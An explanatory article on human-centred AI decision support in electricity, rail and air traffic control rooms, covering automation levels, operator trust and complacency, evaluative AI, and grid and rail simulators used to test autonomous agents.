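# Human-centred AI for decisions in electricity, rail and air traffic control: transparency, trust and acceptance

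## Control rooms in three networks and the human-centred concerns

Transmission grids, railways and airspace are networks that trained people run in real time from control rooms. Grid operators manage the flow of electricity over high-voltage lines. Train dispatchers and signallers decide which train uses which stretch of track, and when. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft at safe distances from one another. Software has supported this work for decades, largely by collecting measurements and raising alarms. Newer systems, many of them called artificial intelligence (AI), also recommend decisions or carry them out.

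Human-centred AI is designed around the abilities, responsibilities and needs of the people who use it or are affected by it. In a control room it raises three concerns: whether operators can see what a system is doing (transparency), whether they rely on it as much as they should (trust), and whether they will use it at all (acceptance). Researchers often study the three networks together because the work is similar. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) compares scenarios from grid, rail and air traffic organisations and finds the same features in each: a very large number of possible actions, uncertain forecasts, conflicting goals, several parties to coordinate with and little time. The networks differ more in how long an operator has to act and in the consequences of a mistake.

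### Relieving an overloaded power line

A transmission system operator, such as RTE in France or TenneT in the Netherlands, runs a high-voltage grid. Each line has a thermal limit. Too much current heats the conductor, which then sags towards the ground or nearby trees, and protective equipment may disconnect the line. Control room staff cannot simply send the power another way, because electricity divides among all available paths according to physical law. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that when one line drops out, its load moves to the others and may overload them in turn.

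Operators can, however, change the paths. Lines, generators and loads meet at substations, where they connect to conductors called busbars. A switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another, and while it is closed the substation acts as a single junction. If the operator opens the coupler and divides the lines between the busbars, the substation becomes two junctions and power takes new routes through the surrounding grid. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying power stations to raise or lower their output is expensive. Engineers often spend a lot of time designing these switching patterns by hand, according to *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Solving Optimal Transmission Switching with De-energization* (2025), a study of RTE's lower-voltage network.

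The number of possible grid layouts grows quickly as operators reconfigure more substations. Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, examined part of the 110 kV grid in the north of the Netherlands, where new solar parks were expected to cause large overloads. They allowed changes at only seven substations. Reconfiguring one substation gave about 200 possible layouts, two gave about 15,000 and three about 600,000. At one second per power-flow calculation, checking all 600,000 would take about a week.

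Mussi and colleagues define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. The Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 illustrates this. UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the inquiry by the association of European grid operators, traces the blackout to a Swiss line that tripped at 03:01 after a flashover to a tree. A neighbouring line took up much of the load and could carry it for about 15 minutes, but the operators did not know this limit. At 03:11 the Swiss centre telephoned Rome to ask for a 300 MW cut in Italian imports, which took ten minutes to carry out. By these figures, the last time to decide was about 03:06, five minutes before the call. The cut was also too small. The second line failed at 03:25, Italy lost its remaining links to the European grid about 12 seconds later, and the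 Italian system collapsed two and a half minutes after that. Sicily did not have full power again until 21:40.

Switching decisions can do similar damage. On 4 November 2006, a planned switch-off of a line in northern Germany overloaded neighbouring lines, and half an hour later the continental grid broke into three parts within 15 seconds, according to *SPARC* (2026), a study of grid failures. On 8 January 2021, the loss of one heavily loaded coupler at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia split the European grid in two. *Security-Constrained Substation Reconfiguration Considering Busbar and Coupler Contingencies* (2026) notes that moving a single line to the other busbar would have prevented the split.

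To guard against such chains, operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element. RTE applies the rule strictly on its 63 kV and 90 kV lines, some of which cross roads and buildings. It allows no overload on these lines, even after a fault, and may choose to black out a small area instead. Operating rules name a lead operator in advance, usually by region. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, RTE researchers Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) say the lead operator should remain responsible even when an AI assistant takes part.

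### Re-ordering trains after a delay

Suppose a regional train is ten minutes late and will reach a junction at the same time as an express. The dispatcher can hold the regional train, which delays it further, or let it go first and slow the express behind it. The dispatcher can also change a train's track, platform or speed. Each choice affects trains elsewhere on the network, because a busy timetable has little slack and delays spread from one train to another.

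According to Mussi and colleagues, accidents and technical failures require a decision within minutes, while a temporary obstruction or a change in demand may allow anything from minutes to a few hours. Dispatchers in a regional control centre decide for their own area. They must coordinate with neighbouring centres, train companies and maintenance crews, so a solution that looks good locally can move the delay to the next region.

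An ordinary misjudgement in rail control causes delays and missed connections and reduces capacity. It seldom causes deaths, because signalling equipment normally stops two trains from entering the same section of track. When that equipment fails and staff authorise movements by hand, there is less protection and a signaller's error can be fatal. Evidence about a rescheduling tool is therefore mainly evidence about delay, not safety.

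### Keeping two aircraft apart

Air traffic control has the most exact rule of the three. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 nautical miles between aircraft in en-route airspace below 60,000 feet, or 3 miles in some areas with good surveillance coverage. Aircraft closer than that must be at different heights. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets the vertical minimum at 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Aircraft without the equipment for reduced separation need 2,000 feet from about 29,000 feet upwards.

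The hard part is noticing that two aircraft will break the rule. A controller first looks for aircraft at the same level, discards the pairs that clearly will not meet, and then works out how close the remaining pairs will come. *Conflict Detection*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, gives an example. One aircraft is 100 nautical miles from a crossing point and flies at 400 knots, so it will arrive in 15 minutes. A second aircraft is 20 miles further from the crossing point but flies 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile every minute. When the first aircraft reaches the crossing point, the second will be only 5 miles behind, and the gap will keep shrinking. The controller therefore has to change the altitude, heading or speed of one of them.

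A controller who spots a conflict between aircraft fifteen minutes ahead can resolve it with a small correction. If the controller misses it, an automatic short-term conflict alert gives at most about two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research. The result may be a loss of separation, an abrupt late manoeuvre, or a collision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that controllers bear the ultimate responsibility for operational safety. If a tool is wrong once in a hundred times, the controller is therefore still answerable for that error.

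### Dividing the work between operator and machine

Early writing on automation used a single scale, such as the ten levels Sheridan and Verplank described in 1978, which run from a human who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) explains that the computer offers a complete set of options on the second level and narrows them to a few on the third. A single scale gives one score to a system that may automate some parts of a job heavily and others hardly at all. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered a way to choose which of four functions to automate (sensing, analysing, deciding and acting) and the level for each.

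In the earlier example of the overloaded line, meters report currents and switch positions, which is sensing. A simulation forecasts that the line will exceed its limit at two in the afternoon, which is analysing. Choosing a substation layout is deciding, and sending the remote commands that move the switches is acting. Grid operators already have a good deal of machine help with sensing and analysing, but little with deciding.

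Deciding is also the function that causes the most trouble when automated. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) draws on earlier research to conclude that automating any of the other three functions tends to produce more benefits, fewer problems and greater acceptance. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) partly explains why. Automated sensing and analysis can improve human performance even when they are right only about 70% of the time, because the person still forms the judgement. Misplaced trust does more harm when the person has to either comply with an automated decision or refuse it, or either rely on an automated action or step in. The 70% figure would be an unwise target for a control room in which one missed overload can matter more than a hundred correct readings.

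Three broad divisions of work follow from how the four functions are shared. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call them AI-assisted full human control, joint human-AI decision-making and full AI-based control; the shorter names are assistance, joint control and autonomous control. For the overloaded line they might look like this:

| Division of work | The AI | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Forecasts the overload and shows a few switching plans with their effects | Picks a plan or devises another, then operates the switches |
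| Joint control | Looks for plans in parallel and can itself switch at agreed substations | Also plans and switches, and accepts, rejects or edits the AI's proposals |
| Autonomous control | Detects the overload, chooses a plan and carries it out | Sets goals and limits, supervises, and takes over after a fault |

Joint control needs two-way communication because both parties can operate switches, so each must know what the other is about to do. Under autonomous control, the system must be able to hand work back when something fails. One control room can also combine these divisions of work. For example, a grid company might let software act alone on a minor substation but only advise on a major one. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists three similar divisions for the AI4REALNET project, which covers all three networks.

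The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a design can have a high level of both. The operator of the "autonomous" system in the table's last row might be able to set clear limits and intervene quickly, or might have almost no control.

### Transparency, trust and acceptance

Transparency is how far an operator can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. One way to provide it is an explanation, which is information about why the system produced a particular output. Another is a display that shows the load on every line before and after a proposed switch, which gives the operator a good view of the plan without any justification. Mussi and colleagues argue that simple explanations can themselves require blind trust, because the operator has no way to check them. They would let operators try out alternatives and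 see how the system responds.

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires or by watching behaviour. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust, which has to be established by testing the system. Definitions of trustworthiness vary, and Mussi and colleagues include transparency in it, alongside safety and robustness. Treating transparency separately makes it possible to ask whether it helps operators notice that a system is untrustworthy. Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be trustworthy at all, because it has no motives or moral obligations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues respond to this objection by treating trustworthiness as compliance with stated ethical requirements.

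Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, so it should change as the situation does. A congestion tool may give sound advice on ordinary weekdays and poor advice during a storm that its makers never simulated. An operator with calibrated trust would follow the tool on those weekdays and check it closely during the storm. An operator who trusts it too little wastes good advice, while one who trusts it too much is prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it omits, without enough checking.

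Acceptance can mean willingness to use a system or willingness to act on a particular piece of its advice. A controller can be glad to have a tool and still reject most of its suggestions. Conformance, which is how closely the system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen, can affect acceptance independently of the solution's quality.

A tool might advise an air traffic controller to turn an aircraft ten degrees left, and show both predicted paths, the closest distance between them and the reason for the turn. The controller understands all of it but would rather have the other aircraft climb, and gives that instruction instead. The tool is transparent, but its advice had low conformance and the controller did not accept it. A grid tool might produce switching plans that look familiar and that operators have approved for months, while its simulation leaves out the limit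 on a busbar coupler. The operators accept the tool even though this omission makes it untrustworthy, and nothing goes wrong until the coupler carries a heavy load.

### Learned systems, optimisation and rules

Much of the software that people call AI in these control rooms does not use machine learning. Some of it follows hand-written rules, such as reconnecting a line once its load falls below a set value. Some of it uses optimisation, in which engineers describe the network mathematically, set a goal and limits, and the program searches for the best solution it can find. In machine learning, by contrast, a program adjusts its own internal parameters using data or trial and error, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand.

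The distinction affects transparency. An engineer can read a rule and inspect an optimiser's goal and constraints, even if its answer is surprising, but can learn very little from a neural network's parameters. Transparency alone does not make rules and optimisers safe, because they fail wherever their designers left something out.

Reinforcement learning is the kind of machine learning that grid researchers have used most for switching problems. A software agent observes the state of the network, chooses an action, and receives a number called a reward. Over many repetitions it develops a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Agents train in a simulator so that their mistakes can't cause real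 blackouts. RTE's open-source Grid2Op, for example, simulates a grid in five-minute steps.

The method is appealing because switching decisions come in sequences, and a move that helps now may block a better one later. Viebahn and colleagues tested this on their Dutch example. At each step, a "greedy" program tried all of the roughly 200 single-substation changes and chose the best one at that moment. It reduced the overloads but did not remove them. A simple reinforcement learning agent removed them all with changes at two or three substations. The test covered one simulated day on a small part of a grid, and the greedy program could not look ahead, so the result is clearer evidence for planning over time than for learning.

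Working systems often combine methods. Viebahn and colleagues report that winners of RTE's international competitions for grid-running software used expert rules, brute-force simulation and reinforcement learning together. Railway traffic management still relies heavily on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues. In air traffic control, a medium-term conflict detection tool compares predicted flight paths, which requires no machine learning. A finding about operators' trust in one of these systems may not apply to another, so it helps to ask how any "AI" in a control room reaches its output.

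### How far autonomy has gone

In all three networks, machines have long acted alone where a person would be too slow. Protective devices disconnect overloaded lines, railway signalling stops trains, and collision-avoidance equipment aboard aircraft issues climb or descend instructions to pilots without waiting for a controller. People still make most decisions that involve trade-offs.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI decision support in electricity control rooms was still at an early stage. GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, only advises operators. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (September 2026) reports that operators increasingly use optimisation to choose substation layouts, and that no operator can compare thousands of candidates in real time. This use of optimisation already moves part of the decision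 to the machine, because the operator sees only the options that the search selects. Newer systems, such as the autopilot of the Swiss grid company Swissgrid and the FAA's SMART tool, automate particular parts of planning or operation rather than an operator's whole job.

Railway automation has gone furthest in driving. The industry's Grades of Automation run from GoA0, manual operation without automatic protection, to GoA4, in which trains run unattended, as they have on some metro lines for decades. These grades describe how trains are operated, but a person or system must still decide when a driverless train may go. The Swiss Federal Railways' Rail Control System supports that task by monitoring traffic and providing routing options, and Deutsche Bahn has developed an automatic dispatching assistant. Mussi and colleagues report that in 2025 railways were exploring, among other arrangements,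 rescheduling systems that decide and act under human supervision.

Air traffic control remains the most dependent on people. In 2025, supervisors still decided whether to split or merge sectors, the blocks of airspace divided among controllers, without an integrated tool to support them. Europe's SESAR programme expects teams of humans and AI to take on such tasks eventually. The AI could make recommendations that a supervisor can question, act once a human has approved ("management by consent"), or run fully automatically, with humans able to revise its decisions only afterwards.

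## What human-factors theory predicts

Human-factors research is the study of how people work with machines. Its main theories of automation come from chemical plants, aircraft cockpits and laboratory tasks, and most were developed before control rooms used machine learning. They still make predictions that researchers can test with grid operators, train dispatchers and air traffic controllers, such as who will recover best when a tool fails.

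### Ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. Designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

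Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades too, since people learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which the next generation would never acquire.

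The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. An operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time. For example, a grid operator who has approved automatic switching plans all morning might know that every line is within its limit but not which line has been close to its limit since eight o'clock.

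Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even motivated people could not watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. Alarms can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task when the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough.

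The paper's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Automatic systems should fail obviously. If operators have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, it should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the idea to the discipline itself, which relies mainly on training, procedures, design and automation and can also make problems worse.

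Marot and colleagues expect a similar problem in grid control rooms. Operators know their area's equipment and electrical behaviour in depth, and persuasive recommendations could gradually erode that knowledge. If Bainbridge is right, operators who have mainly supervised a tool should handle its failure less well than colleagues who still do the work by hand, and regular practice should narrow the gap. Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and on plant experience, and did not measure these effects experimentally.

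### Situation awareness and recovery from failure

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what a system is doing now and what it is likely to do next. If automation reduces it, operators should recover less well from failures as the machine does more of the work. Some researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. More automation improves results and reduces workload in routine operation, but makes the outcome worse when the automation fails.

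The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each of which compared different degrees of automation (DOA) on the same task. More automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance after a failure. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

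Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies in the meta-analysis included participants other than students, and that those four show little of the predicted pattern. One, with air traffic controllers, found no relation between the degree of automation and any of the six outcomes in the meta-analysis. Another, with airline pilots, found better routine performance but supplied no data on recovery. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the results may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but doubt that they carry over to complex work.

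The same two researchers then tested the prediction with licensed nuclear crews in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). The crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator, with varying amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. With more automation, they had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

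Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not made the automation fail. A valve in the simulated plant stuck open while the procedure system kept working, so it is unsurprising that more help from that system did no harm. They also objected that the awareness measure recorded whether crews knew which readings mattered, but not whether they knew the current values. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased. The first objection is more serious, because a test of the lumberjack effect requires the automation itself to fail. But it shows only that the prediction is untested for expert crews, not that it is correct. An experiment in a grid or rail control room would have to make the AI fail without warning and compare operators who had received different amounts of help from it.

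Transparency is one possible way to protect situation awareness. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found that it improved performance when automation controlled individual components. A further experiment did not reproduce the benefit when automation carried out whole procedures. AI agents act more like automation that carries out whole procedures, so the benefit may not extend to them.

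### How trust forms and becomes calibrated

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match trust. A dispatcher may trust a rescheduling tool but not use it because there is no time to set it up, or distrust it and use it anyway because five trains need attention at once.

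In their account, trust rests on information about performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the tool works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. A dispatcher might know that a tool has reduced delays for a year (performance) and understand how it ranks trains (process), but not know that its designers built it only for commuter traffic (purpose). Trust that rests on only one of the three is fragile. A new tool has no track record, so operators' early trust may depend largely on what the supplier says it is for.

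Lee and See distinguish calibration from the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust reflects differences in a tool's capability, and specificity is whether the operator trusts the right function at the right time. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time on ordinary days and 60% of the time in storms. An operator who expects 85% on ordinary days and 80% in storms has noticed that storms matter, but has poor resolution and will rely on the tool too much in bad weather.

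Trust also changes with a delay. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the change well, and that a model of this kind explained 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance in one set of experiments. A simplified version is

dT/dt = (C − T)/τ,

where T is trust, C is the capability the operator observes, and τ is a time constant. After a sudden drop in capability, trust closes about 63% of the gap in a time τ. If τ is two hours and a storm lasts one, trust has closed only about 39% of the gap when the storm ends.

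Trust also affects whether operators use a tool, and using it affects their trust because they see how it behaves. An operator who switches it off may never find out that it has improved. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one operator to full automation and another to full manual control. A small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one, because operators can learn to work around the constant one. Estimates of the reliability below which trust falls sharply range from 60% to 90%, so no single figure can serve as a design target. People who rate their own ability highly and the tool's poorly tend to work by hand.

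A system's resemblance to its user can influence acceptance largely independently of its capability. Lee and See cite research in which people preferred software whose manner matched their own personality, and experiments with air traffic controllers have since examined the related effect of conformance.

They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which may mean less trust. They recommend showing how past performance varied with the situation, revealing intermediate results and simplifying the algorithm. A simpler, less capable tool may produce better results overall if operators can judge it well. The theory predicts that these measures will increase reliance where the tool is good and reduce it where the tool is poor. An average trust score cannot test this prediction, because the average also rises when a display increases trust regardless of how well the tool performs.

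### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency is insufficient monitoring of a system that usually works. It overlaps with automation bias, which produces errors of commission (following wrong advice) and omission (missing what the tool did not flag). In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

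*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, explains complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with monitoring for attention, and simple practice does not remove it. The review found automation bias in novices and experts, individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

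Lee and See describe experiments that fit this explanation. People with several tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught nearly all of them. Experienced pilots with several tasks also often missed failures. In another experiment, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved participants' later detection of failures. These results suggest that competing tasks matter more than the half-hour limit Bainbridge cited, and that a busy control room may be riskier than a quiet one. They don't show that complacency is a matter of character. In one study, people who scored high on a scale of complacent attitudes detected 53% of failures, while low scorers detected 19%.

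Later work complicates the claim that expertise offers no protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counted nine studies in its 2025 sample that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that found it under those conditions. Several of the other studies that found bias recruited online workers, who had little reason to check the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology software, notes that bias also occurs when people have a single task, perhaps because the output is hard to verify, and that findings on time pressure conflict.

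*Stuck on Suggestions* also describes a useful measure of how often a person abandons a correct judgement for the system's wrong one. To use it, researchers must record the operator's judgement before showing the advice. Errors made with a tool are weak evidence of bias by themselves, because the operator might have made them without it.

### When checking stops paying

Operators may also check less for a good reason. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice with probability p, and a check catches wrong advice with probability d. If each error that gets through does harm L, a check prevents p·d·L of harm on average. A check also takes time and attention, which we can value at c in the same units as L, so it is worthwhile when p·d·L > c. With d = 0.8, L = 1,000 and c = 5, checking is worthwhile when p is above 0.00625.

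If p = 0.01, a check saves 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8, which is more than its cost of 5. If the developers improve the tool until p = 0.001, a check saves only 0.8, which is less than its cost. The break-even point is p = c/(d·L) = 0.00625, or one error in 160 pieces of advice. An operator who weighs effort against benefit will stop checking once the error rate falls below that point. The table gives the expected costs for 1,000 pieces of advice.

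| Error rate (p) | Total cost with checks | Total cost without checks | Cheaper choice | Loss from missed errors under that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 | 10,000 | Check | 2,000 |
| 0.005 | 5,000 + 1,000 = 6,000 | 5,000 | Do not check | 5,000 |
| 0.001 | 5,000 + 200 = 5,200 | 1,000 | Do not check | 1,000 |

When p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the total cost drops from 7,000 to 1,000 and the loss from missed errors halves, even though nobody checks any more. If p falls only to 0.005, the tool makes half as many errors as at first and skipping the checks still gives the lower total cost, but the loss from missed errors rises from 2,000 to 5,000. Operators save the effort of checking, while passengers or electricity customers may bear the consequences of the missed errors.

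Lee and See mention a similar suggestion from the psychologist Neville Moray, that apparently poor monitoring may sensibly balance the effort of looking against the chance of a failure. Effort does seem to affect behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, as the sum would predict for a higher c.

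The calculation treats d as fixed, but Bainbridge's argument implies that d falls when operators stop checking, because their skill fades. Suppose d drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and a change in the grid then pushes the error rate back up to 0.01. A check would now save 4 on average and cost 5, so operators have no reason to resume checking. The expected cost is 10 for each piece of advice, compared with 7 before the tool improved.

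The calculation also leaves out rare disasters, which can dominate L because it is an average. If one missed error in 10,000 causes a blackout that costs 100 million, this adds 10,000 to L. A check then saves about 8.8 even at p = 0.001, so it becomes worthwhile. Without checks, such a blackout would occur about once in 10 million pieces of advice, too rarely for any operator to learn the risk from experience.

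The error rate also varies. A tool might be wrong once in 100 times during storms and once in 10,000 times otherwise. If storms account for 9% of its advice, it is wrong about once in 1,000 times on average. Checking looks pointless at that rate, yet each check during a storm still saves 8. Calibrated trust, which here means checking only in storms, therefore costs least.

### Evaluative AI

The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2023 that explanations, a common response to overreliance, often do not fix the underlying problem. A conventional tool chooses an answer, then gives reasons for it. The operator can accept the answer, reject it or repeat the analysis, but the explanation does little to help them compare alternatives. Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the tool gives evidence for and against several options, including any the operator suggests, without recommending one.

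When a power line is overloaded, an evaluative tool might show that one switching plan removes the overload but leaves a coupler heavily loaded, while another needs three more switching operations but would still work if any line were lost. The operator weighs these points and decides. Miller argues that people make difficult decisions by forming a few hypotheses and testing them against evidence, so a tool should support that process. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as an application of this approach and say that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

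Bainbridge offers some support for letting people choose between options. People who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice at thinking through the problem. Choosing between options preserves at least some of that practice. But Bainbridge also observed that people solve problems much better without time pressure, and cited an experiment in which a computer aid worsened results because participants still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

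Evaluative AI in effect requires the operator to do something like a check on every decision. In the constructed example, that would not be worth the effort at p = 0.001 unless it also preserved skill or prevented rare disasters. The delay matters too. If comparing the evidence takes four minutes longer than reading a recommendation, a grid operator has time to do it when an overload is forecast for the afternoon, but an air traffic controller with two minutes' warning of a conflict does not.

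The format still leaves room for bias, because the tool selects the options and the evidence, and an operator may read only what supports a first impression. A fair test would compare evaluative and recommending versions of the same tool and measure how often operators choose badly when the tool's analysis is wrong, how long they take, and how well they later perform without the tool.

### High automation with high human control

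Evaluative AI keeps the choice with the operator by automating less of the decision. Shneiderman argues that designers do not always have to reduce automation to keep people in control. In his two-dimensional framework, published in 2020, the goal for many systems is high automation with high human control. A digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags, must act too fast for human control.

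Experience in aviation gives some support to rejecting a single scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an FAA working group which found that several airlines had based policies on a simple scale of automation levels and later abandoned those policies. Pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle in ways that do not fit such a scale. Marot and colleagues likewise want grid operators to keep a high level of control as automation increases.

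One objection to the framework is that its two dimensions conflict at the moment of decision, because the software either opens a coupler without waiting for consent or waits for the operator to decide. A defender can answer that operators also exercise control beforehand, by setting goals and limits, and afterwards, by reversing an action. This answer holds for a switching plan that the operator can undo in a minute, but not for a blackout.

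Bainbridge's argument implies that high automation may erode the skill and up-to-date understanding of the system that operators need to control it. A design could therefore rate high on both automation and human control when it enters service, then lose much of that human control over the following years even though its controls have not changed. Operators also cannot meaningfully control decisions that arrive faster than anyone can assess them.

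These objections do not refute Shneiderman's claim, which is about what good design can achieve, but they do mean that having an override is poor evidence of control. To test for control, researchers would need to give operators a bad automatic action and see whether they notice it, stop it in time and cope afterwards, both when the system is new and after long use.

### Trustworthiness and reliability

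The philosophers Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes questioned in 2010 whether it makes sense to call technology trustworthy, as engineers and regulators often do with AI. On one view, trusting something means judging that it will probably do what one needs. A machine can be trustworthy in this sense, but the word then means little more than "reliable". On a richer view, trusting someone means believing they have a suitable motive, such as goodwill or a sense of obligation. Nickel and colleagues concluded that this richer notion does not apply straightforwardly to machines.

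Mark Ryan went further in 2020, arguing that AI fails the conditions for trust between people because it has no emotions and cannot answer for its actions. AI can satisfy the purely rational account of trust, but Ryan considers that reliance rather than trust. Ryan also argued that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to treat it as human and draws attention away from the developers and organisations responsible for it.

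Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but say that it embodies those of its designers. An operator can therefore judge its purpose without imagining that it means well. Lee and See also describe an experiment in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust fell quickly in both when performance declined, but participants' beliefs about how others saw them affected only their decisions to delegate to the supposed person. This may be because they felt solely responsible when working with a machine.

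The experiment shows that people's attitudes to machines partly resemble their trust in other people, but not whether machines deserve trust in the philosophers' sense. That question matters little to an operator choosing whether to follow a switching plan, because either side of the dispute would ask how reliable the tool is in the present conditions. It matters more after a failure. If a tool can only be reliable or unreliable, questions about honesty, care and blame belong to the people who designed, approved and used it. The dispute also affects surveys, because an operator who reports high trust in "the system" may mean the software, its supplier or the colleagues who tested it.

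## Autonomous agents tested in simulated networks

Researchers can let an agent run a simulated network alone to measure how reliable it is before any operator has to depend on it. In most of these tests, a computer calculates a score from the simulation's records, but in a few, qualified people watch the agent and grade it. The two methods can give different results. For example, British air traffic control instructors failed two agents on safety although neither had let aircraft come too close together.

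### Three open simulators

Most learned switching agents train on Grid2Op, RTE's grid simulator. At each five-minute step, the agent receives the current state of a synthetic grid, including the flow on every line and the voltage at every substation. For the grid in *HUGO* (2024), a study of switching agents, the state consists of 4,295 numbers. The agent can rearrange a substation, switch a line in or out, or change the output of power stations, and it can simulate an action's immediate effect before choosing it. AI4REALNET's *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, a 2024 position paper, counts more than 65,000 separate switching actions, plus 200 that vary continuously.

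A run ends early if the grid fails, usually because overloaded lines disconnect one after another. *HUGO* describes a scoring system in which an agent that does nothing gets 0, and one that does worse can fall to −100. A score of 60 therefore measures improvement over doing nothing, not the percentage of time the agent kept the grid running.

Flatland, which the Swiss and German railways developed with AI researchers, represents a rail network as a grid of square cells. The track in each cell determines which neighbouring cells a train can enter. Each train is an agent that chooses one movement per time step. Trains break down at random, so others have to wait or find another route. An agent may receive information about the whole network or only about the track near it. The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of trains.

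The 2026 Flatland competition, which Egli (2026), in *Flatland-rl*, announced as part of AI4REALNET, scores each run with a single formula. If a run has N trains and lasts at most T time steps, and Rᵢ is the sum of train i's penalties, written as a negative number, then

score = 1 + [max(R₁, −T) + … + max(R_N, −T)] / (T × N).

A perfect run scores 1. According to the Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*, the penalty is 1 point for each step of delay at the destination, 50 for a missed intermediate stop and 250 for a collision. Suppose ten trains run for up to 1,000 steps. If one arrives 200 steps late, another misses a stop and the rest run perfectly, the score is 1 − 250/(10 × 1,000) = 0.975. The formula thus treats a collision as equal to 250 steps of delay, though any railway would consider it far worse. Each train's penalty is also capped at T, the maximum number of steps, so once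 a train reaches that limit, its further failures do not lower the score.

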